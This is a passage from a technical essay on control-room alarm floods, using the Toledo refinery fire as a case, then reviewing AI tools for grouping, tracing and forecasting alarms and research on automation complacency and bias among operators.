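At about 6:32 they opened two small valves to the ground. Shortly before 6:39 they removed the cover from a two-inch valve on the side of the drum and opened that too, without anyone in the control room knowing. The vapour cloud probably drifted to the crude furnace and ignited at 6:46. Both brothers died of their burns. At 7:04 a board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve to the gas plant, 83 minutes after the crew opened it.

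### What the operators had on their screens

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console recorded 3,712 alarms. The 10-in-10 limit allows 720 in 12 hours, so the operators received just over five times the limit, an average of one alarm every 12 seconds. The count includes alarms from the three minutes after ignition, but the fire caused few of them. From 7 a.m. onwards only two 10-minute periods had fewer than 10 alarms, and for a total of four hours the rate was above 50 per 10 minutes.

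The limit is meant for one operator, and two were on the night shift. From 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. the console received 765 alarms, an average of 102 every 10 minutes. Even if the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have been in flood, with an average of 51 every 10 minutes.

Many of the 765 alarms were repeats. They came from 203 sources, six of which produced 47 percent of the total. The most frequent alarm, which sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30, indicated high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. It was the best clue to where the naphtha was coming from, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

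CSB concludes that dead bands and delays would have made the flood more manageable. They would have helped, but probably not enough. Even if each of the 203 sources had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 alarms in 10 minutes, well inside the range that EEMUA calls hard to cope with. The clue about the gas plant would have been one line among about 200. To get below the threshold, engineers would also have had to group or suppress alarms with a common cause.

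At the same time, an alarm that the operators needed was missing. The reading from a gas detector near the fuel gas drum passed its alarm limit at 6:30, 16 minutes before the ignition. A horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room, leaving only the numerical reading available there. At 6:39 the reading showed that the gas around the detector was concentrated enough to burn. Flood measures count only the alarms that sound, so they would not reveal this fault.

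The disagreement between the drum's two level gauges was also strong evidence that the drum contained naphtha rather than amine solution. The radar gauge correctly showed that the liquid had reached the top of the measured range. The other gauge calculated the level from the liquid's weight, assuming the density of amine solution, which is close to that of water. Naphtha is only about 67 percent as dense, so this gauge stopped at 67 percent and never set off its high-high alarm. The refinery had no alarm for a disagreement between the gauges until it added one after the fire.

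### How much the flood explains

The CSB lists the alarm flood as a contributing cause and concludes that it overwhelmed the board operators and delayed their response to critical alarms. The clearest example is the seven minutes before the radio call, but an earlier call would probably not have stopped the overflow. Naphtha was entering the gas plant at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the top of the flow meter's range. The drain to the flare system could remove about 9,800 barrels a day and the sewer drain an estimated 15,600, but liquid kept reaching the furnaces with both open. Stopping the overflow required closing the valve to the gas plant, so the more serious delay was the 54 minutes between the drum's first alarm and when a board operator made the connection.

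The CSB says that the operators might have made it sooner with fewer alarms. This is plausible, since both had taken part in the decision to send naphtha to the gas plant half an hour before. But they also lacked information that fewer alarms would not have given them. Nobody had told them about the closed outlet, and they regarded the gas plant as a place to store naphtha, so they expected a high level in the tower. That may be why one of them shelved the tower's level alarms.

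A similar incident had occurred at the refinery in November 2019. After a loss of steam, an operator opened the same valve for the same reason, and naphtha flowed through the same bypass into the fuel gas drum. That crew cut off the flow before any liquid reached the furnaces. The investigation led only to measures against a blockage elsewhere in the gas plant, and the company did not effectively pass the lesson on to its board operators. An operator who knew about the 2019 incident would have had a much better chance of recognising the same problem, even during an alarm flood.

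### Safeguards that depended on people

The refinery's hazard studies had covered an overflow from the gas plant's tower into the fuel gas drum. Their listed safeguards included an operator's response to the tower's alarms, which the operator shelved on the night of the fire. The tower's relief valves could protect it from bursting but could not keep liquid out of the bypass. The safety instrumented systems were on the furnaces, downstream of the drum, so they could act only after naphtha had entered the fuel gas pipes.

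The original design for the gas plant included an interlock that could have prevented the overflow by closing the naphtha valve when the tower's level got too high. In 2016 a review team deleted it, noting that it was "good design" but that the relief valve was enough for the scenario under review. The team was thinking of excess pressure, and nobody had yet identified the route through the bypass. The interlock would have worked at any alarm rate, which is a strong reason to prefer it to relying on operators, who are least able to respond during an upset.

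Refinery policy also gave every employee the right and the responsibility to stop anything unsafe, and some operating procedures explicitly allowed qualified operators to shut a unit down. People used this authority that day, but too late. In the morning a field operator warned by radio, "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this", but the emergency shutdown of the naphtha unit began only after the pipe had broken. At 6:27 in the evening the coordinator ordered the whole refinery to shut down, when the furnaces were already smoking. Nobody stopped the crude unit in the hours between, when doing so would have prevented the fire. One board operator had considered the situation a "normal upset" and believed that "we can get this".

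CSB describes stop-work authority as a last resort because it requires one person to disagree with a group during a stressful event. It also recommends stronger training in its use, especially for alarm floods. The refinery's new owner has since adopted a more definite procedure for the crude tower, which lists the conditions under which the crew must shut the unit down or put it on circulation. According to CSB, those conditions would have applied before noon on the day of the fire. Fixed limits mean that operators do not have to judge how serious the situation is when they have the least attention to spare.

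### Why a monthly average can hide a flood

The 1 percent target in ISA-18.2 allows 7.2 hours of alarm flood in a 30-day month (720 hours). The CSB objects that all of those hours can fall on one shift. A seven-hour flood would occupy more than half of a 12-hour shift, and the site would still meet the target if it had no other floods that month.

CSB published the Toledo console's figures for 2022. The last column below converts the percentages into hours:

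| Period | State of the plant | Alarms per hour | Share of time in flood | Hours in flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Operating | 4.85 | 0.18% | 1.3 |
| February | Operating | 5.65 | 0.30% | 2.0 |
| March | Operating | 8.13 | 1.32% | 9.8 |
| April | Shutting down for maintenance | 7.20 | 1.10% | 7.9 |
| May | Shut down | 2.72 | 0.60% | 4.5 |
| June | Shut down | 2.44 | 0.53% | 3.8 |
| July | Starting up | 31.17 | 13.13% | 97.7 |
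| August | Restarting after a partial shutdown | 15.39 | 3.94% | 29.3 |
| 19 September | Operating | 9.46 | 0.69% | 0.2 |
| 20 September | Upset and fire | 254.50 | 68.75% | 16.5 |

The good figures for May and June mean little because the plant was not running. July, when it restarted, had more hours of alarm flooding than all the other listed months combined. Similarly, the company's own data at Texas City showed far more incidents during start-ups than in normal operation. A yearly or monthly average mixes these dangerous periods with weeks when very little could go wrong.

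Toledo would have failed the monthly test, because the flood on 20 September had lasted nearly 12 hours by the time of the ignition, or about 1.6 percent of the month. But the monthly figure is available only after the month ends, and it ignores how severe each flood was. A 10-minute period with 11 alarms counts the same as one with 281. Forty-three scattered periods just above the threshold, which an operator might handle without much trouble, give the same result as one continuous flood of seven hours.

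On 19 September the console was in flood for only one 10-minute period, yet by 23:45 water was already overflowing into the naphtha. The chain of upsets started while the alarm rate was low, when the operators would have had hours to deal with it. A low alarm rate is good for operators' workload, but it is little evidence that the alarms they need exist and have sensible limits.

ISA-18.2 advises companies to analyse the number of alarm floods and each flood's duration, alarm count and peak rate, but it sets no targets for these measures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2024) therefore recommended that ISA add targets, at least for the peak rate. This was one of seven recommendations that the CSB announced with its report. None went to BP, which had sold its share of the refinery in 2023. The CSB also announced an estimate of $597 million in property damage, including loss of use.

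Targets for individual floods would reveal a bad shift even when the month's overall figures were good. They would not show which alarms were useful, and a company could meet them by suppressing alarms that operators need. A review of each flood would have to cover the alarms that distracted operators and those that should have sounded but didn't.

The refinery has partly done this. Its new owner, Ohio Refining Company, issued a revised alarm policy in June 2023 but still judged floods by their share of the month. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company later added the EEMUA guidance and began to measure floods daily as well as monthly. It also records each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes, and its process control team reviews each case and decides what to change. CSB accepted these measures in December 2024.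 It says a review of the alarms themselves has "significantly improved" the crude unit's console, but it does not give alarm rates from before and after the review.

Accident reports can't establish how common such alarm systems are, because investigators examine plants where something has already gone wrong. There is indirect evidence from Norway, where Johnsen and Park work. They cite research that found the oil and gas industry gave too little attention to human factors, both in development projects and in daily operation. They also cite a British study that found regulation had a lasting effect on companies' willingness to consider human factors. Norway's offshore regulator requires companies to use ISO 11064, the international standard for control room design. BP, by contrast, had belonged to the ASM Consortium since 1994, and its own guidance set a limit of 10 alarms in 10 minutes,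 but neither prevented an alarm flood that lasted nearly 12 hours.

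## Using AI to reduce, group and predict alarms

Engineers can prevent many nuisance alarms without AI, and a company that skips this work pays for software to sort alarms it could have prevented.

### Remedies that need no AI

In alarm rationalisation, engineers and operators review each alarm and ask what the operator should do about it, how long he has and what happens if he does nothing. If nobody can name an action, the engineers remove the alarm but keep the measurement in the log. The methanol tank's low-pressure alarm passes this review because the operator can open the bypass or slow the pump. An alarm that signals the start of a pump fails if the operator has just started the pump himself. The review also sets limits and priorities, so engineers have to repeat it when equipment changes, as when the Toledo drum got a new level gauge with a different scale.

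Dead bands and delays reduce chattering. Suppose the tank's pressure, read every ten seconds, is 10.4, 9.8, 10.3, 9.7, 10.5, 9.9, 10.2, 9.6, 10.6, 9.8, 11.1 and 12.3 millibars. With only a limit at 10 millibars, the low-pressure alarm sounds five times in under two minutes. With a dead band that keeps the alarm on until the pressure is back at 12 millibars, it sounds once and clears at the last reading. With a 20-second delay, it never sounds because each dip lasts only one reading.

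A wide dead band keeps an alarm active after the problem has passed, and a delay leaves operators less time to respond. The level in the Toledo drum rose from 65 to 89 percent in under two minutes. At that rate, it would have risen at least 4 percentage points during a 20-second delay, twice the gap between the drum's high and high-high alarms.

Engineers can also suppress alarms by plant state, for example by silencing a tank's low-pressure alarm while the tank is empty for maintenance. This works only if the rule matches what the equipment is actually doing. On the evening of the Toledo fire, the gas plant was supposed to be out of use, and a rule that silenced alarms on every out-of-service unit would have hidden the high-level alarms on the tower that was about to overflow.

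These remedies help much less with a real disturbance that spreads through the plant. In *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, Manca and Fay (2024) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have commonly used for tests since 1993. Its alarm system had filters and dead bands and produced no chattering alarms, but 300 abnormal situations set off 7,343 alarms, about 24 each.

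Operators may need only a few of the alarms they receive. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that two alarms would have been enough in a three-day alarm flood. Those researchers were analysing recorded data, but an operator needs to know which two alarms matter while the flood is still going on.

### Matching a flood to earlier floods

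A recurring disturbance tends to set off similar alarms each time. In alarm flood classification, software compares the alarms so far in the current flood with a library of past floods, each labelled with its cause. If it finds a match, it can show the operator the likely cause and a suitable response.

The hard part is deciding what counts as similar. Sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare DNA, lines up two lists of alarms in order and scores how well they match, for example by adding 2 points for each match and subtracting 1 for each missing or different alarm. If the library contains the flood A-B-C-D and the new alarms arrive as A-C-B-D, the best alignment has three matches and two gaps, for 4 points. An unrelated flood, A-E-F-D, has two matches and two mismatches, for 2 points. B and C may have swapped places only because two pressures crossed their limits seconds apart,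 so a widely used version of the method accepts swaps between alarms that are close in time. The related flood then scores 8, and the unrelated one still scores 2.

Other methods ignore the order in which alarms sound. One compares new alarms with a template for each kind of flood, which lists the alarms that sounded in at least half of the past cases. It handles stray alarms well but confuses floods in which the same alarms sound at different speeds.

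Manca and Fay's own method makes more use of timing. It turns each alarm into a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per minute, and slides many small patterns of weights along the rows to measure where and for how long each pattern fits. A classifier then estimates the probability of each known kind of flood. A separate test checks whether the current flood is about as close to its nearest neighbours in the library as they are to one another. If it isn't, the software labels it as a new kind.

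Manca and Fay compared this method with four earlier ones on 310 simulated alarm sequences of 14 kinds. Given the complete sequence, it correctly classified a median of 100 percent of the known kinds, compared with 92 percent for the template method and 77 to 87 percent for the other three. With only the first 10 minutes of alarms, the best methods reached 63 to 66 percent, and their accuracy peaked only after one to two hours. At Toledo, black smoke came from the crude furnace just 10 minutes after the fuel gas drum's first alarm.

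The comparison with Toledo is not exact, because the simulated alarm rates are fairly low. A higher rate gives the software more evidence in the first 10 minutes of a flood but leaves the operator less time to use the result.

A library also has no match for a kind of flood the plant has never had. The researchers removed each of the 14 kinds from the training data in turn and checked whether the software recognised it as new. They scored each method by averaging the percentage of known floods it classified correctly and the percentage of new floods it flagged as new. Their method scored 94.7 percent at its best setting and 87.9 percent on average over all settings. The second figure is the fairer guide, since a plant can't know the best setting for floods it has not yet had. No method separated known from new floods perfectly. A wrong match may leave an operator worse off than no match,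 because they start by looking in the wrong place.

Such a library could preserve events like Toledo's near miss in November 2019. But someone has to label each alarm flood with its cause. If the label had come from the 2019 investigation, which dealt only with a blockage elsewhere, it could have sent the operators to the wrong equipment.

Evidence from real plants is scarcer, partly because companies hesitate to release their alarm records. *Advances in alarm data analysis* (2019) did compare a classifier with sequence alignment using a real gas-oil separation plant.

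### Tracing the cause

The first alarm in a flood is not necessarily the closest to the cause, because the timing of each alarm depends on where engineers set its limit. Methods for tracing causes therefore use a graph, in which an arrow from one measurement or alarm to another means that the first affects the second.

Software can use a graph to compare explanations by Bayes' rule. Suppose two tanks on the same nitrogen main both raise low-pressure alarms within an hour. In this invented example, the main has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and each tank's own valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking. The chance that both valves stick independently is 1 in 1,000,000, so a failure of the main is 100 times as likely, and the software can group the two alarms under the main.

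Engineers can draw the arrows from plant diagrams, or software can estimate them from data. One common measure is transfer entropy:

T(X→Y) = H(Y now | Y's past) − H(Y now | Y's past and X's past)

H measures uncertainty, so T is how much knowing X's past reduces the uncertainty about Y that remains once Y's own past is known. Granger causality similarly tests whether adding X's past to Y's own past makes forecasts of Y more accurate.

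Neither measure proves that one alarm causes another. When the nitrogen main fails, a small tank loses pressure sooner than a large one, so its alarm regularly comes a minute earlier. Software given only these two alarms may identify the small tank as the cause of the large tank's alarm, and the operator would inspect the wrong tank. Some methods are meant to find only the order in which alarms usually occur. In *LMT* (2026), which learns a graph from the text of alarm records, an arrow from feed to reactor suggests that feed alarms tend to precede reactor alarms.

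In *Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) try to remove false causal links from graphs of how process variables affect each other. Process measurements change slowly, so each depends strongly on its own recent values, and under the usual measures of causality this can look like the influence of another variable. The researchers first estimate how much of a variable's change comes from its own dynamics and how much from each other variable. They keep only the statistically significant influences, remove any cycles, and then search for the simplest graph that fits the data. They report fewer redundant links in tests on several faults in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, but say the method needs validation on other processes. Removing cycles is also a simplification, since control loops and recycled streams create circular causation.

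Several faults may be present at once, so *MATERO-RCA* (2026) searches a finished graph for the set of causes that together explain the active alarms. It considers only variables from which arrows lead to an alarm, which makes the search faster, but it can miss a cause if the graph lacks an arrow. At Toledo, naphtha reached the fuel gas drum through a bypass that operators had opened that day. A graph of the gas plant's normal piping would have had no arrow for liquid taking that route, so the software could not have suggested it.

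### Forecasts and false warnings

Forecasting is meant to give the operator time to act before the first alarm. The simplest forecast divides the distance to the limit by the rate of change, as in the eight-minute warning for the methanol tank.

Most trends in a process variable such as pressure reverse before they reach an alarm limit, so a warning based on the trend alone would often be false. In *Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate the remaining time for past trends and choose a warning threshold that would have kept the share of false warnings within a tolerable limit. They also allow for chance, because a threshold that gave 2 false warnings in 100 past trends could easily have a true rate of 5 percent. A further check uses the trend's starting value, slope and duration to judge whether it is likely to continue. The paper includes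 numerical and industrial examples. The method assumes that the distribution of remaining times stays the same, which is least likely to be true during a start-up.

Machine-learning forecasts can combine many measurements, as commercial products like the one at Port Arthur do, but they face the same problem with rare events. Here is an illustration with invented rates. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute windows, and a real event occurs in 10 of them. A forecaster detects 90 percent of the events and gives a false warning in 2 percent of the other 4,310 windows. It produces 9 true warnings and about 86 false ones, so more than nine out of ten warnings are false, although both rates sound good. The table keeps detection at 90 percent and varies the false-positive rate:

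| False-positive rate | True warnings a month | False warnings a month | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 86 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 9 | 22 | 29% |
| 0.2% | 9 | 9 | 51% |

Whether 86 false warnings are too many depends on what the operator has to do in response. Spread over 60 twelve-hour shifts, they come to an average of fewer than two a shift. That is acceptable in exchange for nine early warnings if each false one only requires a glance at a trend, but far too many if each one requires shutting down equipment. An operator who has seen ten false warnings in a row also has good reason to take the eleventh less seriously.

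### Explanations from language models

Language models can turn the labels, graphs and probabilities that the methods above produce into sentences. *FaultExplainer* (2024) uses a language model to write explanations from a description of the process and a statistic for how far the measurements, taken together, have moved from normal. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (2026), the language model chooses among several diagnostic programs and interprets their output. Suppliers are also marketing such tools, and Emerson says its *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026) will condense alarm floods into prioritised summaries.

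*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the most demanding of the recent tests. A general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 5, managed upsets in the Tennessee Eastman simulation with no operator involved. When an alarm sounded, the model received a summary of trends, margins and projected times to each limit. It then chose one of twelve listed diagnoses and one action. A separate program checked every action against fixed limits and tested changes to set points or control structure in a six-hour simulation before allowing them.

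With the language model, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 runs, while basic automatic control failed in 15. However, the language model may have contributed little to this result. In those 15 runs, a fixed table of rules with the same summary and checks kept the plant within its limits equally well. The existing advanced control designed by experts also succeeded in all 39 runs. In the 15 hard runs, the language model held one reactant feed about 19 percent below the level that the experts' control used, which reduced production.

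The language model did better at diagnosis. It named the true cause in all 15 of those runs, while the rule table did so in only 2. But Alhazmi counts a run as correct if any of the model's diagnoses was right, and the model could give up to 12 in a run. An operator reading a series of different diagnoses would not know which one to believe. In one hard case, the same model, set to reason less, diagnosed a sticking valve when the real cause was the feed composition, and the plant tripped. The summary also has a maximum length, so in a severe flood the software has to leave some information out of what it sends to the language model.

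Alhazmi, Li and colleagues, and Manca and Fay all used the same simulated plant, so the good results from their three different methods are weaker evidence about real plants than results from three separate sites would be.

### Using the operator's gaze

An alarm is also a nuisance if the operator has already seen the problem coming. Herdt and colleagues tested whether eye tracking can identify such alarms. Their 24 participants, all engineering students, watched a set of measurements and clicked on any that they expected to raise an alarm within four seconds, while also keeping the level in a tank within range. The software replaced the usual chime and yellow highlight with a silent yellow outline if the participant had looked at the measurement at least twice shortly before its alarm and the measurement had also met a preset condition, such as being close to its limit.

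The participants preferred the quieter alarms, but they did not control the tank significantly better with them. They were more likely to have predicted the muted alarms than the unmuted ones, but the software also muted many alarms that they had not predicted. The paper gives both 65 and 125 as the number of muted alarms in 432 trials, so it is unclear how often the software muted an alarm.

Fluctuating measurements were muted the most, but their predictions were not the best. The researchers suggest that people may look repeatedly at a value because they are unsure about it. This is a serious problem for the method, because an alarm matters most when someone is looking at the right number and misunderstanding it. At Texas City, for example, the board operator saw the tower's level reading fall and took it as a good sign.

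### What grouping can hide

The main objection to all these methods is that software that hides or groups alarms can conceal an important one. At Toledo, the best clue to the source of the naphtha was a flow alarm that sounded 22 times in one minute. It had the pattern of a chattering alarm, so software trained to remove nuisance alarms could well have removed it.

Grouping alarms can hide a second fault even when the software diagnoses the first correctly. Suppose the nitrogen main fails, and the software groups the low-pressure alarms from 20 tanks into one line. One of the tanks also has a leak. When the operator restores the main, 19 tanks recover, but the leaking tank keeps losing pressure, and its alarm stays grouped under a problem the operator believes is fixed. Software can reduce this risk by returning an alarm to the main list if it does not clear with the rest of its group.

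AI advice also adds messages. If a site ran 100 forecasters like the one in the illustration, each for a different event, it would get about 8,600 false warnings a month, or about two every ten minutes. That is a fifth of the rate that defines an alarm flood, not counting any real alarms. A company should count AI messages along with alarms when it measures the operator's load.

The full alarm list should remain available alongside the summary, because operators need it to check the summary and investigators need it afterwards. But the list offers little protection against a faulty summary during an alarm flood, when operators need the summary because they have no time to read the list.

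A firmer rule is never to suppress safety-critical alarms. Engineers have to decide in advance which alarms are critical, and they can start from the hazard studies. Toledo's studies counted the operator's response to the gas plant tower's alarms as a safeguard. If the control system had kept every such alarm on the active list, the board operator could not have shelved those alarms three minutes before the overflow. However, the list of critical alarms must stay short, or those alarms will themselves cause an alarm flood.

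The remaining safeguard is to test the software on kinds of alarm flood that are new to it, as Manca and Fay did by withholding each kind in turn. A plant can do the same with its own records and with faults staged in a simulator. The test should measure how often the software misidentifies a new flood as a familiar one and record which critical alarms it moves out of view. Operators should also use the software during the test, because a correct diagnosis doesn't help if they are too busy to use it.

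## Automation complacency and automation bias

An operator who has time to use the software's diagnosis may still accept it without checking it. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means following automated advice, or failing to act when there is none, instead of weighing the available evidence. Complacency often leads to bias, but an operator can also look at every relevant reading and still do what the software recommends.

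Automation bias produces errors of commission and omission. Suppose the nitrogen valve on the methanol tank sticks and the software wrongly identifies a faulty transmitter as the cause. An operator who accepts this diagnosis and orders a new transmitter makes a commission error, because he follows wrong advice. If the software raises no warning, and the operator misses the falling pressure because he was relying on the software to alert him, he makes an omission error.

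### Trust, reliance, fatigue and loss of skill

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the software will perform well, whereas reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to it. An operator can distrust a system and still rely on it because he has no time to do otherwise. Reliance isn't a fault in itself, since everyone on a plant relies on relief valves.

Research on warning systems also uses "reliance" in a narrower sense. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the warning is silent. The board operator at Texas City relied on the silent level alarm in this sense, though no AI was involved.

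Fatigue and loss of skill can look like complacency from outside, but they need different remedies:

| Term | Example at the methanol tank | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The operator believes that the software's diagnoses are usually right | An honest record of its errors, if the belief is wrong |
| Reliance | He leaves the pressure trend to the software | Nothing, if the software is good enough for the task |
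| Automation complacency | He has time to ask for a reading of the local gauge and doesn't, although a wrong diagnosis could let air into the tank | Experience of the software's failures |
| Automation bias | He blames the transmitter because the software does, although the nitrogen flow on his screen points to the valve | Weighing the flow reading before he decides |
| Fatigue | After many shifts in a row he checks everything less, including equipment with no automation | Rest |
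| Loss of skill | He doubts the diagnosis but can no longer work out the cause himself | Practice |

### Two hard cases

Suppose an operator accepts the software's diagnosis without checking it because three other alarms are active. If one of them means that a compressor will trip in two minutes, he is right to deal with that first and is not complacent. If all three are trivial and the diagnosis concerns the methanol tank, he is probably complacent. The software's log would show the same skipped check in both cases, so an investigator also needs to know what else was happening. If operators on that console often have to choose between checking a diagnosis and responding to an urgent alarm, the company has a staffing or alarm problem.

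Another operator opens the bypass because the software recommends it. The advice is correct, though he could not say why, so an experiment that counts errors would not detect anything wrong. Whether he was biased depends on what he would have done if the evidence had contradicted the advice. If the nitrogen flow was on the screen and he would have opened the bypass whatever the reading, he was biased and lucky. But following the advice was sensible if he had only thirty seconds, the software had a good record on this fault and an unnecessary opening would do little harm. He can check the software's diagnosis without understanding how it was reached, by asking a field operator to read the local gauge.

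### Constant and variable reliability

The classic experiment comes from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

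After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. Everybody had the same manual tasks, so workload alone can't explain the difference. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. The effect therefore seems to occur only when the automation's reliability is constant and other work competes for attention, as is usually the case for a board operator.

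### A diagnostic aid in a simulated process

Experiments by Bahner and colleagues in Berlin came closer to process control. They asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which automatically kept oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within range. Valves could leak or block and sensors could fail. A diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a sequence of actions, which the student carried out.

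The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after 10 seconds, so the researchers could count the readings each student looked at. The students also had to record one value every minute and click on a symbol as soon as it appeared.

The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On a second day they trained with the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in this training. The main test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid reported and diagnosed the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

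At the first missed fault, 80 percent of the students who had only heard the warning made an omission error, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. By then the first group had also experienced a miss, and seems to have learned about as much from it as the others had from training.

Training on missed faults did not make students less likely to follow the false diagnosis. Overall, 74 percent followed it, with almost equal proportions in the two groups. Those who followed it had looked at an average of 49 percent of the relevant readings when checking the first nine diagnoses, compared with 89 percent for those who rejected it. The researchers excluded one student for not following instructions, which left 23, so each group's percentages are based on about a dozen people at most.

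In an earlier experiment by the Berlin researchers, students instead met false diagnoses during training. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than a control group but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had met.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a newer version of the simulation with 88 engineering students, all of whom had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The aid carried out the repair itself once a student confirmed its diagnosis. Half the students met a false diagnosis at the start. All then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. The table gives the number who followed the final, false diagnosis:

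| Experience before the final diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Even the group with no earlier failure did far better than the 74 percent in the 2008 experiment. These students also checked over 90 percent of the relevant readings, compared with about 60 percent in 2008. The entry test may have helped, but the two experiments differed in other ways too.

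The researchers stopped the simulation after the final diagnosis and asked the students what they had looked at. Of the 11 who had followed the false advice, six had not checked everything they needed to. Four had opened every relevant reading but seemed not to have taken the information in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". One had seen the contradiction and followed the advice anyway. A log of screen views would have shown a complete check for five of the 11.

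### How attention explains both

Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies of both and proposed an account based on attention. Manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, leaving less for monitoring the automation. The same shortage can affect how operators use advice, because weighing evidence takes more attention than accepting a recommendation. The Berlin results fit this account, since 10 of the 11 students who made errors in 2010 had either not looked or not taken in what they saw.

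Their review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected experts, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions could prevent it. This is compatible with the Berlin figures, where training on failures reduced the errors a great deal but did not eliminate them.

Reichenbach and colleagues describe how the problem could develop. Each correct recommendation raises the operator's trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. Usually this saves effort without causing harm, which encourages the operator to check even less the next time. A failure has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

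The study's data support the effect of failures better than the gradual decline in checking. Among students who had met no failure, trust rose during the first three half-hour blocks, but the amount of checking did not change significantly over the two hours. Students who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the false one than students who had received five. At the end, students who had met an early failure were still checking more of the relevant readings than the others (97.4 percent compared with 92.0 percent). Changes in trust did not match changes in checking, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for measuring what operators check.

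### Why checking may fade in a plant

Operators use a system for months or years, so two hours may be too short to show how it affects them. If a system gives one wrong recommendation in 200 and an operator gets three recommendations a shift, the operator will see an error about once in 67 shifts, or every four and a half months at 15 shifts a month. At the same rate of use, the longest run of correct diagnoses in the Berlin experiment would last only about seven shifts.

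If errors occur independently, the chance that n recommendations contain none is 0.995ⁿ. After two months, or 90 recommendations, 64 percent of operators would have encountered no errors, and after 200 recommendations, 37 percent would still have encountered none. An operator who spent four minutes checking every recommendation would spend more than 13 hours for each error he could find. Nearly every check would confirm what he already expected, while other alarms and telephone calls needed his attention.

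Five operators sharing the console would receive 225 recommendations a month between them, so the group would see about one error a month. But each operator would learn of the errors the others saw only if somebody recorded them and passed them on.

### Who took part in the experiments

None of these experiments tested process operators. The Berlin participants were engineering students, and those in 2008 had never used the simulation before. Experienced operators might notice an implausible diagnosis sooner, but they also have more competing work and may have used the same system for years. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts are affected too, so it is risky to assume that experience solves the problem, but their finding can't be used to predict the error rate at a refinery.

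More recent research on AI has done little to fill this gap. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, searched four databases in May 2025 and analysed 25 studies in depth. Two concerned chemical plants and one concerned oil and gas. Twelve examined trust, usually through questionnaires and interviews, but few measured it rigorously. Only 11 of the 25 involved users in evaluating the system, and three of those also involved them in designing it.

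The control-room experiments of 2025 and 2026 also leave the question open. The eye-tracking study of nuisance alarms used students, and Alhazmi's test of a language model involved no operator. Researchers have tested an AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant, a setting closer to the industry's own work.

### How much checking is enough?

The definition of complacency assumes that somebody knows how much checking the situation warrants. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two researchers who study how people supervise machines, turned this into an objection in 2000. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

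1. An operator with several things to watch can't watch any of them all the time.
2. For each one there is an optimal rate of checking, which depends on how often it fails, how much a missed failure costs and how much other work a check displaces.
3. An operator who checks at exactly this rate will still miss some failures.
4. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that he checked too little. To prove that, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate and show that he fell below it.

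Suppose the optimal rate for checking a gauge is once every 20 minutes, and a certain fault shows on it for only 5 minutes. An operator who checks at that rate will miss three-quarters of these faults. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki's conclusion that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

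For a single recommendation, the calculation behind the second step is simple. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss if the wrong advice goes through, and c is the cost of the check. With p at 1 in 200, d at 90 percent and c at €10, a check pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds about €2,200. An operator could reasonably skip it for a small adjustment to steam use but never for advice that might let air into the methanol tank. When three other alarms are active, c includes whatever may go wrong with them during the check.

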